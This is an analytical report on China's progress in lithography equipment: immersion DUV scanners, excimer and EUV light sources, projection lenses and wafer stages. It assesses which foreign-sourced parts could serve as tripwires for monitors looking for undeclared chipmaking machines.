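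The rule does not seem to guarantee customers for Chinese scanners, though Tom's Hardware concludes that it does. Lithography accounts for nearly a quarter of global spending on chipmaking equipment, according to Nikkei Asia. If the rule counts by value, a fab with a typical budget could import every scanner and still pass, as long as two thirds of its other equipment was Chinese. As reported, the rule also concerns whole machines, so a Chinese scanner with a foreign lens would presumably count fully as Chinese.

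The rule helps a monitor in two ways. It reduces the number of innocent foreign orders, although the exemption for advanced lines weakens this effect where it would help most. It also creates records in China. Reuters found in public procurement data that state-affiliated bodies had placed 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan, or an average of 2 million yuan (roughly $290,000) each. The science ministry paid about 110 million yuan for a single older-type SMEE scanner, so nearly all of these orders must have been for parts or minor equipment. Outsiders can learn something about the open supply chain from such records, but a secret program would presumably keep its orders out of public tenders.

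### The immersion scanners of 2026

The immersion DUV scanner that Chinese firms began to produce in 2026 is the best test of this, but nearly everything known about it comes from unnamed sources.

On July 27, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making the machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A day later, a single source named the company to Reuters as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital, and it has since taken in teams from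 SMEE and Yuliangsheng. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) summarises a September *Financial Times* report that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 machines by the end of 2026. All About Industries gives another figure, six, from Chinese media.

Adding these numbers together would be a mistake. Chinese analysts told Asia Times that Yuliangsheng, SMEE and Aishengna share one team of engineers. They said that SMEE moved its immersion technology and staff to Yuliangsheng in 2025, and that the team is now at Aishengna, still developing SMEE's SSA800 design. Corporate and recruitment records support part of this account by showing that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng have the same address. TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* notes that nobody has confirmed the corporate structure on the record. Still,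 one program with several names explains the reports better than three rival programs all based in Shanghai.

The gap between five and 12 is harder to explain. The larger number may include prototypes, or the plan may have grown over the summer. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had already delivered its first five systems. If so, the company had met its target for the year by then, and delivering 12 by December is plausible. But three days earlier, The Information's sources had described those deliveries as still to come, so at least one account is wrong about the timing.

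Reports about testing also conflict. The *Financial Times* reported that SMIC had been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025. In May 2026 the Chinese outlet ICSmart, citing a source at a chip foundry, wrote that no SSA800 had entered a commercial fab and that the machine seemed to be at a shared research centre in Shanghai. The reports could both be right if the two machines are different or if SMIC was running its tests at the centre. By September 2026, according to the *Financial Times*, SMIC and other chipmakers had bought scanners and were trying them on simpler chips, while still using ASML's machines for production.

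"Mass production" is therefore a misleading description. Five machines are less than 4 percent of the roughly 130 immersion scanners that ASML ships in a year, and Chinese fabs are still deciding whether the Chinese machines are good enough. Observers compare the design to a model that ASML introduced in 2008. ICSmart accepts a speed of 150 wafers an hour for the SSA800, against 330 for ASML's best, but dismisses claims of a stable 90 percent yield. Korean experts in *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026) expect initial yields of 10 to 20 percent and two to three years of testing. Such low yields and long testing would ruin a commercial chipmaker, but a government that wanted a small number of AI chips badly enough might accept them.

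### Which parts are still foreign

About 70 percent of the SSA800's components are Chinese, according to media reports cited by Asia Times. The Chinese parts include the two-stage system from Beijing U-Precision, temperature control from Naura, and an exposure system from a state optics institute in Changchun. The builders still import the rest or find it on the secondary market for used machines and parts. Among these parts, Asia Times lists Zeiss lenses, the light source, a mirror for the laser, the vacuum chamber and the software that synchronises the moving parts.

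SMEE itself makes bolder claims. At a trade show in March 2026, it described its technology as "100 percent in-house," according to City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026*. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that by November the company was claiming 90 percent local sourcing. These claims don't necessarily contradict each other or the 70 percent figure. SMEE sells several kinds of machine, most of them much simpler than an immersion scanner, and a company can design a machine in-house and still buy parts for it abroad.

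The *Financial Times* account is more useful to a monitor than any of these percentages because it specifies where Chinese suppliers lag. An immersion scanner has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen major groups, and Chinese suppliers lag in two of them, projection lenses and light sources. Some of Yuliangsheng's prototypes still use foreign versions of both. Even if China were competitive in all the other groups, a monitor would still have two strong candidates for a tripwire.

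Japan also supplies some critical parts, but the reports do not identify them. Gigaphoton's lasers are Japanese, so the light source is an obvious guess.

The news coverage also disagrees about who caused this year's delays. The earliest detailed summary of The Information's story, Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026), mentions the Japanese parts and, separately, delays at "local suppliers". TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) also separates the two. Tom's Hardware's later overview combines them and attributes the delays to the Japanese suppliers. The earlier reading is almost certainly right, since a story about a Shanghai factory is unlikely to call firms in Japan "local".

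The difference shows how far the Chinese parts have come. If Chinese suppliers are holding up a run of five scanners, some of their parts work in a prototype but are not yet available in volume. The builder then has a reason to look abroad for replacements, which is when a monitor is most likely to notice an order.

China's own industry leaders have a similar view of their suppliers. In early 2026, SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of Naura, the memory maker YMTC and the design-software firm Empyrean called the country's toolmaking industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They wanted a national effort to consolidate it, so they had a reason to stress its failings. But their article, in the journal *Science and Technology Review*, also claimed breakthroughs in EUV lasers, stages and optics, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. They saw integrating these as the unsolved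 problem and wanted it done by 2030. By their account, China has many parts that work separately but few that anyone has proved together in a machine.

Aishengna looks like an early attempt at such consolidation. Huawei is trying to do something similar for the suppliers by investing in firms that make the missing parts and helping to get their products into fabs. Lin Qingyuan, the Bernstein analyst, described Huawei's role to the *Financial Times* as project management. Lin also warned that US restrictions could speed up the work by pushing Chinese fabs to cooperate with local suppliers. Fabs have little reason to spoil wafers on an unproven Chinese machine while they can still buy from ASML, but they may have no better choice if they lose that option.

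## Lasers and light sources

The light source is one of the two parts of an immersion scanner that Chinese suppliers still struggle to make. For EUV, several Chinese teams are building light sources that work differently from ASML's, so they may never place the orders a monitor would expect from someone copying ASML's machine.

### How an excimer laser works

Immersion scanners get their 193-nanometre light from an argon fluoride (ArF) excimer laser. Argon and fluorine do not normally bond, but *Key Technologies and Applications of Excimer Laser as Light Sources in Lithography* (Jiang, 2022) describes how the laser makes them do so. The laser sends a pulse of 15,000 to 30,000 volts, lasting tens of nanoseconds, through a mixture of argon, fluorine and neon. Some argon atoms lose an electron, some fluorine atoms gain one, and the two kinds of ion join into a molecule that holds together only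 while it has extra energy. The molecule soon gives off that energy as 193-nanometre light and falls apart. This light triggers other molecules to emit in the same way, which produces the laser beam.

The control system has to keep adding fluorine to the laser gas because fluorine reacts with the chamber walls. Too much fluorine weakens the laser because it absorbs some of the light, but too little also weakens it.

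A single chamber cannot easily provide both a very pure colour and high power, so immersion lasers have two. The first makes a weak beam, and prisms and a grating restrict it to a tiny range of wavelengths. The second amplifies it. At 6,000 pulses a second, the two chambers' discharges have to be synchronized to within five nanoseconds, and often within two.

Four figures largely determine whether such a laser is good enough for a scanner:

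- **Power** limits how fast the scanner can expose wafers. Early immersion lasers produced about 60 watts. Gigaphoton's 2013 model reaches 120 watts, according to *GT64A ArF Excimer Laser* (2013), and its maker aimed it at multiple patterning.
- **Pulse rate** is typically 6,000 a second. At that rate, a 60-watt laser puts 10 millijoules into each pulse and a 120-watt laser 20.
- **Linewidth** is the range of wavelengths in the beam. Glass bends each wavelength slightly differently, so a wide range blurs the image. Jiang gives a limit of 0.25 picometres, less than a millionth of a metre divided by a million, for chip generations from 90 to 7 nanometres. The centre of the range must also hold steady, to within 0.030 picometres for 28-nanometre chips and 0.012 for 7-nanometre ones.
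- **Lifetime** depends mostly on the chamber, where the discharge wears away the electrodes and fills the gas with metal dust. Gigaphoton tested one early immersion laser to 20 billion pulses. A laser that fired 6,000 times a second without a break would get there in 39 days.

### RSLaser, Cymer and Gigaphoton

Jiang put Cymer's share of the lithography laser market at over 80 percent in 2022, and at over 90 percent for immersion and other high-end lasers. Gigaphoton had most of the rest. The two companies' products have similar published specifications. Cymer's XLR 700ix holds its linewidth at about 0.3 picometres, according to *ArF Immersion Light Source*. This is consistent with Jiang's limit, because laser makers usually quote the band that contains 95 percent of the energy, while Jiang uses the narrower width at half the peak. A later Cymer model, the XLR 960ix, can run for a year between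 scheduled services, and ICN's *Cymer qualifies new argon fluoride (ArF) light source* reports that it passed qualification on ASML's NXT:2050i immersion scanner.

Beijing RSLaser, where Jiang works, is the Chinese firm trying to replace them. It is hard to place on the same scale because there is little reliable public information about its lasers' power, linewidth or lifetime, or about which scanners use them. The best evidence is indirect. The *Financial Times* reported that some of Yuliangsheng's prototypes use foreign light sources, which suggests that others use Chinese ones, most likely from RSLaser. That would put RSLaser's immersion laser at the prototype stage, and perhaps in qualification now that chipmakers are trying out the scanners.

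Until RSLaser can supply lasers in volume, an order for a foreign ArF laser is a good warning sign of an undeclared lithography machine. Eye surgeons and factories also use excimer lasers, but they do not need two chambers and a linewidth of a fraction of a picometre. The main innocent buyers are fabs that already own immersion scanners, and they mostly need spare chambers and optics. An order for a spare chamber means little because China has hundreds of ASML machines to maintain, but an order for a complete laser from a buyer with no scanner is much more suspicious.

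Chinese researchers are also working on an alternative to excimer lasers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has built a solid-state laser, which uses crystals instead of gas, that produces 193-nanometre light. Shilov's *Chinese scientists create 'breakthrough' solid-state DUV laser light source for chipmaking tools* gives its linewidth as under 880 megahertz, or about 0.11 picometres, which is narrow enough for a scanner. But its power is only 0.07 watts, while a production laser delivers 100 to 120 watts. It is a laboratory device and will not affect purchases of excimer lasers for years.

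### How an EUV source works

ASML's EUV source flattens each droplet of molten tin with a weak laser pulse, the prepulse, before the main pulse turns it into plasma. The main pulse comes from the drive laser, a carbon dioxide laser with a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres. In the plasma, tin atoms that have lost roughly 8 to 14 electrons emit light near 13.5 nanometres. A curved collector mirror gathers part of this light and focuses it on a small opening, the intermediate focus, where it enters the rest of the scanner.

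Trumpf's drive laser weighs more than 17 tonnes and has hundreds of thousands of parts, according to the TMTPost article *厚度决定速度*. The collector mirror is smaller, but the operator has to replace it regularly because tin builds up on it.

Two ratios describe how well a source uses energy. **Wall-plug efficiency** is the share of the drive laser's electricity that comes out as laser light. **Conversion efficiency** is the share of that laser light that the plasma turns into usable EUV light, meaning light within a 2 percent band around 13.5 nanometres. Researchers count only the EUV light emitted into the hemisphere facing the laser.

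*1 μm 激光激发固体 Sn 靶等离子体 EUV 辐射特性实验研究* (胡, 何 and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Lin Nan's team in Shanghai, puts the wall-plug efficiency of high-power carbon dioxide lasers below 5 percent and that of solid-state lasers at about 20 percent. Carbon dioxide lasers have the better conversion efficiency from laser light to EUV light, about 5.5 percent in commercial use. Solid-state lasers are still attractive because they could turn a larger share of their electricity into EUV light at the plasma. Multiplying the two efficiencies gives a share of less than 0.28 percent for a carbon dioxide system and about 0.68 percent for a solid-state laser with a conversion efficiency of 3.42 percent, the best that Lin's team achieved.

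Neither ratio accounts for light lost after the plasma emits it. The collector catches only some of the light and reflects at most about 70 percent of what it catches, and gas in the chamber absorbs a little more. The power the scanner can use, measured at the intermediate focus, is therefore much lower than the power at the plasma. ASML quotes power at the intermediate focus, but laboratories often quote it at the plasma. For example, Lin's team lists a source at ETH Zurich with an output of 23 watts, a 1,300-watt laser and a conversion efficiency of 1.8 percent. Since 1.8 percent of 1,300 watts is about 23 watts, the listed output must be the power at the plasma.

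The standard for comparison is ASML, whose EUV sources reached 250 watts in volume production in 2018, enough for 125 wafers an hour, and now deliver about 600 watts. Van Gerven's *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (2026) reports that the company has also demonstrated 1,000 watts. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, that version should be ready for mass production by 2030.

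### Lin Nan's solid-state source

Lin, a former ASML scientist, leads the best-documented Chinese work on EUV sources. The team fired a solid-state laser with a wavelength of about one micrometre at a plate of tin in a vacuum chamber. Each pulse lasted 5.8 nanoseconds and carried up to 0.6 joules. A moving stage turned the plate so that every shot hit fresh metal. The team's paper describes a solid target, although Asia Times wrote that the team used droplets.

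The team varied the intensity of the laser and measured the light with a detector it had calibrated at a national synchrotron laboratory. As the intensity increased, conversion efficiency rose about fivefold, peaked at 3.42 percent, and then fell because too much of the energy went into other wavelengths. The team estimates that the physical limit for this kind of laser is close to 6 percent.

This is a good result but not a record. The team's own survey lists 4.9 percent from solid tin, achieved by researchers in Florida in 2007, and 3.2 percent from droplets, achieved in 2019 by a Dutch laboratory that works with ASML. Sugiura, Yazawa and colleagues in Japan reached 3.8 percent by hitting the tin from two sides (*Efficient extreme ultraviolet emission by multiple laser pulses*, 2024).

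The 3.42 percent conversion efficiency was measured at the plasma, and the experiment did not produce a steady beam. A scanner needs a far stronger laser and a fresh target tens of thousands of times a second, which a plate cannot provide. To match ASML's 2018 output of 250 watts at this efficiency, the plasma would have to emit 357 watts and the laser would need more than 10 kilowatts, even if the collector caught all the light and reflected 70 percent of it. The team describes one-kilowatt lasers of this type as commercial products and ten-kilowatt ones as a future prospect, so its source is still at the laboratory stage.

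### The Harbin discharge source

Zhao Yongpeng's team at the Harbin Institute of Technology heats tin mostly with electricity. A small laser vaporises some of the tin, and a high-voltage current between electrodes then turns the vapour into plasma. Chinese media put the output at about 100 watts, according to Asia Times, without specifying where it was measured. That would be a sixth of what ASML delivers if it was measured at the intermediate focus. If it was measured at the plasma, much less than 100 watts would reach that focus.

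Analysts told Asia Times that sources of this type are hard to scale up, so engineers usually use them to inspect masks or test photoresist. Still, this may be the closest any Chinese source has come to working in a scanner. Some Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine with a light source from Harbin in Dongguan, near Shenzhen, which would mean the source has reached the prototype stage. But according to Asia Times' summary, Reuters later confirmed only that the Shenzhen prototype generates EUV light and had not yet made working chips by December 2025.

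### The Langdao Silex prototype

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company that grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, showed a complete EUV source at a trade fair in October 2026. Like ASML's source, it uses tin droplets and a collector, but its drive laser is solid-state. According to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), the company's product page lists a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and more than 100 hours of continuous running. EconoTimes adds that the page does not specify where the company measured the power, and that nobody has confirmed that the listed model is the one on display.

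The 15 watts is probably the power at the plasma, and the power available to a scanner is probably below 10 watts. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives the company's conversion efficiency as more than 2 percent, which means about 20 watts at the plasma. For 15 watts to reach the intermediate focus, three quarters of that light would have to survive, but even a perfect collector would lose 30 percent. Both of the company's figures are minimums, so this is not proof, but Lin's team also expects only watt-level output from a one-kilowatt laser at a conversion efficiency of 3 percent.

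That would make the prototype similar to the ETH Zurich source, which researchers built to inspect masks and presented in 2021. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, made a similar comparison with a Korean firm's inspection source. He said of such achievements, "That may be technically true, but it has little significance for commercial chip production" (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

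Langdao's main advance is combining the parts. TMTPost describes the machine as the first Chinese source in which the laser, droplets, collector, vacuum system and controls all ran at once. Exhibition staff estimated that 90 percent of it was Chinese. TMTPost mentions collectors and coatings from Changchun and pumps from Chinese makers, but it does not identify the foreign 10 percent, which a monitor would most want to know. The machine is a complete prototype of a light source, but if it has run only on a test bench, it is still at the laboratory stage.

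### Tsinghua's accelerator

Physicists at Tsinghua University have proposed making EUV light without plasma. Electrons would circle in a storage ring, a type of particle accelerator, where a laser would bunch them so tightly that they emitted light in step. They aim for about a kilowatt of EUV light, possibly enough for several scanners. The source is still a concept, supported by one experiment. In 2021 the group and German colleagues showed on a ring in Berlin that a laser could create such bunches and that they survived one lap. The experiment did not produce EUV light, and a working source would need the bunches to last indefinitely.

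| Source | Reported figure | Where measured | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | About 600 W | Intermediate focus | Volume production |
| Lin Nan's team | 3.42% conversion efficiency | Plasma | Laboratory |
| Harbin | About 100 W | Unknown | Laboratory, possibly prototype |
| Langdao Silex | Over 15 W | Probably plasma | Laboratory |
| Tsinghua accelerator | About 1,000 W (goal) | Not yet built | Concept |

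### How fast the Chinese sources are improving

The available timetables are guesses by people with a stake in the outcome. Langdao's exhibition staff expected mass production in three to five years (2029 to 2031). Reuters' sources said Beijing wanted chips from its EUV prototype by 2028, but 2030 was more realistic. The Korean experts Jo interviewed doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV scanner within a decade. One of them, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, pointed out that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* similarly warns that Chinese companies, universities and local governments compete for attention and money by announcing breakthroughs.

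Cymer published its comparison of drive lasers in 2006, finding a conversion efficiency of about 4 percent with carbon dioxide lasers and 2 percent with solid-state ones. ASML reached volume production 12 years later. Chinese teams can move faster because they know that a tin plasma works and can read three decades of published research. However, nobody has yet run a solid-state EUV source in production, so they have no proven design to copy. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, identifies power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Langdao's 100 hours is about four days, whereas the mirror nearest the plasma in an ASML machine typically lasts more than a year.

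A secret program might not wait for commercial performance, though. A scanner with a 15-watt source but otherwise as good as ASML's could expose 7.5 wafers an hour, if speed falls in proportion to power. Suppose, for illustration, that each wafer needs 15 EUV exposures and holds 60 large AI chips, that the scanner runs half the time, and that a fifth of the chips work. The scanner would then make about 26,000 working chips a year. That is a tiny fraction of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch counted worldwide, but ten such scanners could matter under a strict agreement. With a 100-watt source, a single scanner could make about 175,000 a year.

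### A new design can avoid a tripwire

A program that copied ASML's source would need a huge carbon dioxide laser. Trumpf is the only company that makes one for EUV, and it supplies ASML exclusively, so an enquiry from anyone else would stand out. But none of the Chinese designs needs this laser, so a monitor who watched only for such enquiries would miss the EUV sources being built in China.

Builders may have reasons other than evasion to choose solid-state lasers. A columnist quoted by Asia Times argued that these lasers suit China because its industry is already strong in them and because they avoid patents on carbon dioxide systems. American researchers are also interested in them. *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025) describes a US project to test whether a different drive laser could make EUV sources ten times more efficient. It puts the electricity use of a current EUV scanner at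 up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of about 1.2 megawatts. A more efficient laser would therefore also make a hidden scanner's power consumption less conspicuous.

The purchases to watch differ by design. Buying a one-kilowatt solid-state laser is weak evidence of a lithography machine, since the laser is already a commercial product with other uses. A ten-kilowatt version with nanosecond pulses would have far fewer buyers, but China may well make its own, and the monitor might then see only imports of special crystals or coatings. The Harbin design needs high-voltage equipment and electrodes, which are ordinary industrial goods or easy to make in China. An accelerator would need magnets and radio-frequency equipment, which Chinese laboratories also buy for research.

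A watch list for EUV should therefore cover any laser or discharge system that can produce a useful amount of 13.5-nanometre light, not just the type ASML uses. It should give even more weight to the vacuum and the mirrors coated for 13.5-nanometre light, which every EUV scanner needs whatever its light source.

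## Projection optics and wafer stages

The projection lens is the other part of an immersion scanner in which Chinese suppliers lag. They seem to be further along with wafer stages, though no reliable public measurements of their stages' performance exist. Once either part is made in China, a monitor can track only what its maker buys abroad, such as polishing machines, measuring instruments, glass and sensors.

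### What a projection lens must achieve

The lens sets the numerical aperture (NA) in the Rayleigh criterion. An immersion scanner with an NA of 1.35 can print 38-nanometre features. At the same k₁, a dry lens with an NA of 0.75 would reach only 68 nanometres (38 × 1.35 ÷ 0.75).

The NA is the sine of the angle at which the most slanted rays reach the wafer, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever they travel through. Water has an index of 1.437 at this wavelength, so an NA of 1.35 requires rays tilted 70 degrees from the vertical. Glass lenses alone would have to be impractically wide and long to do this. Immersion scanners therefore combine them with curved mirrors, as Li Yanqiu's textbook *先进光刻机曝光系统光学设计* explains. (The industry still calls the whole assembly a lens.)

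The light waves from each point on the mask also have to arrive at the wafer in step. Wavefront error measures how far out of step they are. An approximate formula gives the brightness at the centre of an imaged point, as a share of what a perfect lens would produce:

brightness ≈ e^(−(2π × wavefront error ÷ wavelength)²)

With a root-mean-square wavefront error of 4 nanometres, at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, the centre of a point's image is 98 percent as bright as a perfect lens would make it. An immersion scanner needs a smaller error, because it works so close to its resolution limit that its images have little contrast to spare. Wavefront error also moves lines sideways, by amounts that depend on their shape and spacing. Designers of immersion lenses therefore aim for less than 1 nanometre. They also try to minimise distortion, which puts parts of the pattern in slightly the wrong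 place even when the image is sharp.

### Polishing, measuring and coating the glass

Small errors add up in a lens with many surfaces. Suppose, for illustration, that a lens has 40 glass surfaces, each departing from its ideal shape by 1 nanometre. In fused silica, the main lens material, a 1-nanometre bump shifts the light wave by about 0.56 nanometres. If the errors are independent, the total is 0.56 × √40, or about 3.5 nanometres. To reduce the total to 0.75 nanometres, the polisher would have to make each surface accurate to about 0.2 nanometres. Engineers can cancel some of the error by adjusting the positions of the lens elements, but they still need extremely accurate surfaces.

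A workshop needs precise measuring instruments as well as good polishing machines, because it can only correct errors it can measure. The usual instrument is an interferometer, which compares light reflected from the new surface with light from a reference surface. Modern lenses use non-spherical surfaces to reduce the number of elements, but the further a surface departs from a sphere, the harder it is to make a suitable reference. After assembly, engineers have to measure the complete lens again, preferably with 193-nanometre light.

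Coating requires different knowledge, mostly chemistry and materials science. An uncoated glass surface reflects about 5 percent of the light that hits it, so 40 such surfaces would let only 14 percent through. *Optical coatings for projection objective immersion lithography* (Bi, Zhang and Shi, 2018) puts the minimum transmission for an immersion lens at 60 percent, which allows a loss of only 1.3 percent at each of 40 surfaces.

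The coatings must also work for rays arriving at angles from 0 to 70 degrees, and rays at the larger angles reflect differently depending on their polarization. Water flows over the last element for years while the laser shines through it. If that element is made of calcium fluoride, the other common lens material, it slowly dissolves without a protective coating. Coating can also ruin the polished shape. One method of making better coatings requires heating the glass above 450°C, too hot for an element whose shape must stay accurate to within a nanometre.

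Bi and colleagues compared three coating designs for a lens with an NA of 1.35. The best design met the targets for transmission, evenness and the delay between polarizations, but the difference in how much it weakened the two polarizations was twice the permitted amount. They conclude that the design can meet the lens's requirements, which overstates the results in their table.

### Chinese lens makers

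The centre of the Chinese effort is the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics (CIOMP), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It works with Changchun Guoke Precision Optics, a company that shares some of its researchers, including two of the three who wrote the coatings paper.

China began developing a scanner that uses 193-nanometre light in 2002. According to Li Yanqiu, engineers finished the first complete lens for it, with an NA of 0.75, in 2017. Its average wavefront error was below 4 nanometres and its average distortion was below 5.7 nanometres. That year, China also started developing immersion lenses with an NA of 1.35. If an immersion lens takes as long as the first lens, it will be ready in 2032. This extrapolation is crude because the engineers now have more experience and money, but the lens is also much harder to make.

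Lens design has progressed faster and does not seem to be holding China back. Li Yanqiu's group published an immersion lens design in 2022 with a wavefront error below 0.75 nanometres and distortion below 0.2 nanometres, and several other Chinese teams had published designs by 2016. These figures describe a design, whereas the 4 and 5.7 nanometres describe a lens that was built, so a monitor should not treat the difference as five years of progress.

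Media reports collected by Asia Times list other firms that contribute parts, including MLOPTIC (a lens 300 millimetres across) and Nanjing Wavelength Opto-Electronic (zinc selenide lenses). Zinc selenide blocks 193-nanometre light, so those lenses cannot be in the path that forms the image. Nikkei Asia reported that Gopptix, another optics supplier, was expanding next to SMIC's plants in Beijing.

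Huawei is funding an alternative through its venture arm, Habo, and a second fund it backs. Both have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which the crystal maker Castech spun off in 2022. According to TNW, the fund paid about $15 million for a 37 percent stake in 2023, which values Zhiqi at roughly $40 million. Zeiss's chip-optics division, by comparison, had revenue of €4.1 billion in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Zhiqi may be very good at individual elements, but a firm that small is unlikely to be close to producing complete immersion lenses by itself.

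Castech may matter more to a monitor than Zhiqi. Castech makes optical crystals for lasers and has named both ASML and Huawei as customers. If its crystals are good enough for ASML to buy, China may not need to import many, although laser crystals differ from the large, flawless blanks that a projection lens needs.

Chinese immersion lenses are probably at the prototype stage. A UBS analysis cited by TNW puts Chinese lithography roughly where ASML was in 2004, when it introduced its first immersion scanner.

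### Where Yuliangsheng gets its lenses

Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Yuliangsheng's scanners use Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss replied that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Both statements can be true if, as industry insiders told the newspaper, the lenses were available on the secondary market in China. TNW notes that nobody in the report alleges anything unlawful.

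The claim seems to conflict with reports that CIOMP supplies the machine's exposure system, because in Chinese usage that term covers both the projection lens and the optics that illuminate the mask. The most likely explanation is that the prototypes differ. CIOMP might supply all the optics for one and only the illumination optics for another.

If Zeiss sells only to ASML, a Zeiss lens on the secondary market must have come from an ASML scanner or a stock of spares. A monitor could therefore check whether the ASML machines in China, including retired ones, still contain their lenses. With serial numbers, it could also trace a lens found in a Chinese scanner to the machine it came from. It would learn nothing from Zeiss's customer list, which would contain only ASML.

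Relying on lenses from ASML scanners also limits what a hidden program can achieve. Each lens taken from a working scanner disables that scanner, so the country gains a machine that inspectors don't know about but no extra capacity. Lenses from broken or retired scanners do add capacity, but their supply is limited. If China made lenses in volume, it would remove both this limit and the tripwire, so this is the most important change to watch for when monitoring immersion scanners.

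### EUV mirrors

EUV optics have to be far more accurate because the wavelength is so short. By the brightness formula, an error of 4 nanometres reduces the brightness of an immersion lens's image by 2 percent, but would leave an EUV image with only about 3 percent of its ideal brightness. Keeping 95 percent would require a total error of about half a nanometre. A bump on a mirror also causes an error of twice its height, since the light travels to the surface and back. If the system has six mirrors with independent errors, each mirror would have to be accurate to about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the size of an atom.

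*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, 2025) cites two people with knowledge of the Shenzhen EUV prototype, who said it lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to get optics like those from Zeiss. One of them credited CIOMP with getting EUV light into the prototype's optical system in early 2025, but said the optics still needed significant refinement. The newest EUV optics would be even harder to copy. According to Zeiss, the projection optics of a high-NA scanner have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tonnes.

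In March 2025 CIOMP advertised for lithography researchers with doctorates, offering "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000). The advertisement suggests that CIOMP is short of skilled people, a shortage that trade records would not show.

### How twin stages work

A scanner must measure each wafer before printing on it. Sensors find alignment marks left by earlier layers and map the height of the surface, which is never perfectly flat. In a twin-stage scanner, one stage carries a wafer through these measurements while the other carries a second wafer under the lens. The two stages then swap places. The scanner uses the measurements to correct the wafer's position, height and tilt during exposure.

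The second stage makes the scanner faster but doesn't make its patterns any finer. At 150 wafers an hour, the speed reported for SMEE's SSA800, each wafer takes 24 seconds. If measuring a wafer takes another 10 seconds, a single-stage scanner, which has to measure each wafer before exposing it, would take 34 seconds a wafer and expose about 106 an hour. A commercial fab would not want to lose 30 percent of its output, but a secret program might accept the loss to get a simpler machine. A monitor that looked only for twin stages could miss such a program.

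A scanner must align each layer accurately with the layers below. Overlay error is the distance between where a layer lands and where it should land. It matters especially in multiple patterning, where the fab prints one set of lines in the gaps of another. If the gaps between lines should be 20 nanometres and the second set lands 4 nanometres to one side, the gaps become 16 and 24. The lines may then touch, or the chip's electrical behaviour may vary too much.

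Overlay error has several causes, including the stage, the lens and the wafer itself, which warps slightly during processing. If these contribute 2, 2 and 1 nanometres independently, the total is √(4 + 4 + 1), or 3 nanometres. Improving the stage to 1 nanometre would lower the total only to about 2.4, so a good Chinese stage cannot fully make up for a poor lens. But much of a lens's distortion cancels out if the fab prints every critical layer on the same scanner, because each layer is distorted in the same way. This helps a program with one or two machines more than a large fab that must move wafers among many.

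### Holding a position to nanometres

Stages float on a film of air or in a magnetic field, because friction would make movements of a few nanometres jerky. Electric motors move them, and the control system continually compares their measured position with the intended one, so a stage can be no more accurate than that measurement.

A laser interferometer measures position by splitting a beam in two. One half reflects from a mirror on the moving stage and the other from a fixed mirror, and the instrument then recombines them. When the stage moves half a wavelength, about 316 nanometres for the usual red laser, the combined light goes through one full cycle from bright to dark and back. Electronics divide that cycle into thousands of steps, each well under a nanometre.

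The weakness of this method is that changes in the air cause measurement errors. Warming the air by a hundredth of a degree changes its refractive index by about one part in 100 million, which produces an error of 3 nanometres over a 30-centimetre path. That is as large as the whole overlay error in the example above.

Encoders largely avoid this problem because their light crosses little air. A sensor reads a very fine grating on a plate a short distance away. The plate must cover the area over which the stage moves, and its lines must be straight and evenly spaced, or have errors that engineers can map and correct. ASML switched to encoders with the NXT:1950i, the 2008 model to which observers compare the Chinese immersion scanner. A close copy would therefore need large grating plates, although its builder could choose interferometers and accept worse overlay.

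The wafer and mask stages must also move in sync. A wafer moving at 0.7 metres a second during exposure travels 0.7 nanometres in a billionth of a second, and the mask moves four times as fast in the opposite direction. A constant delay between the two is easy to correct, but a varying one blurs or shifts the pattern. Media reports list the software for synchronising the stages among the parts that China still imports. Software has no customs code and may cross a border without any shipment, so tracking its import is a poor way to detect undeclared machines, even when obtaining it is a serious obstacle to building them.

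### Chinese stage makers

A research team from Tsinghua University founded Beijing U-Precision, the leading Chinese stage maker. Media reports name the company as the supplier of the SSA800's two-stage system. 배 (2026), in *[중국판 ASML 프로젝트] ②'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부* notes, however, that there is no official confirmation that U-Precision takes part in the immersion scanner project. Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology also do research on precision control and train engineers for the field.

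China's wafer stages seem to be more advanced than its lenses and lasers. The *Financial Times* did not single them out as lagging, and the heads of China's chip industry counted twin stages among its breakthroughs. But neither account gives a measurement, and All About Industries finds no reliable information on the Chinese scanner's overlay accuracy, throughput or long-term stability.

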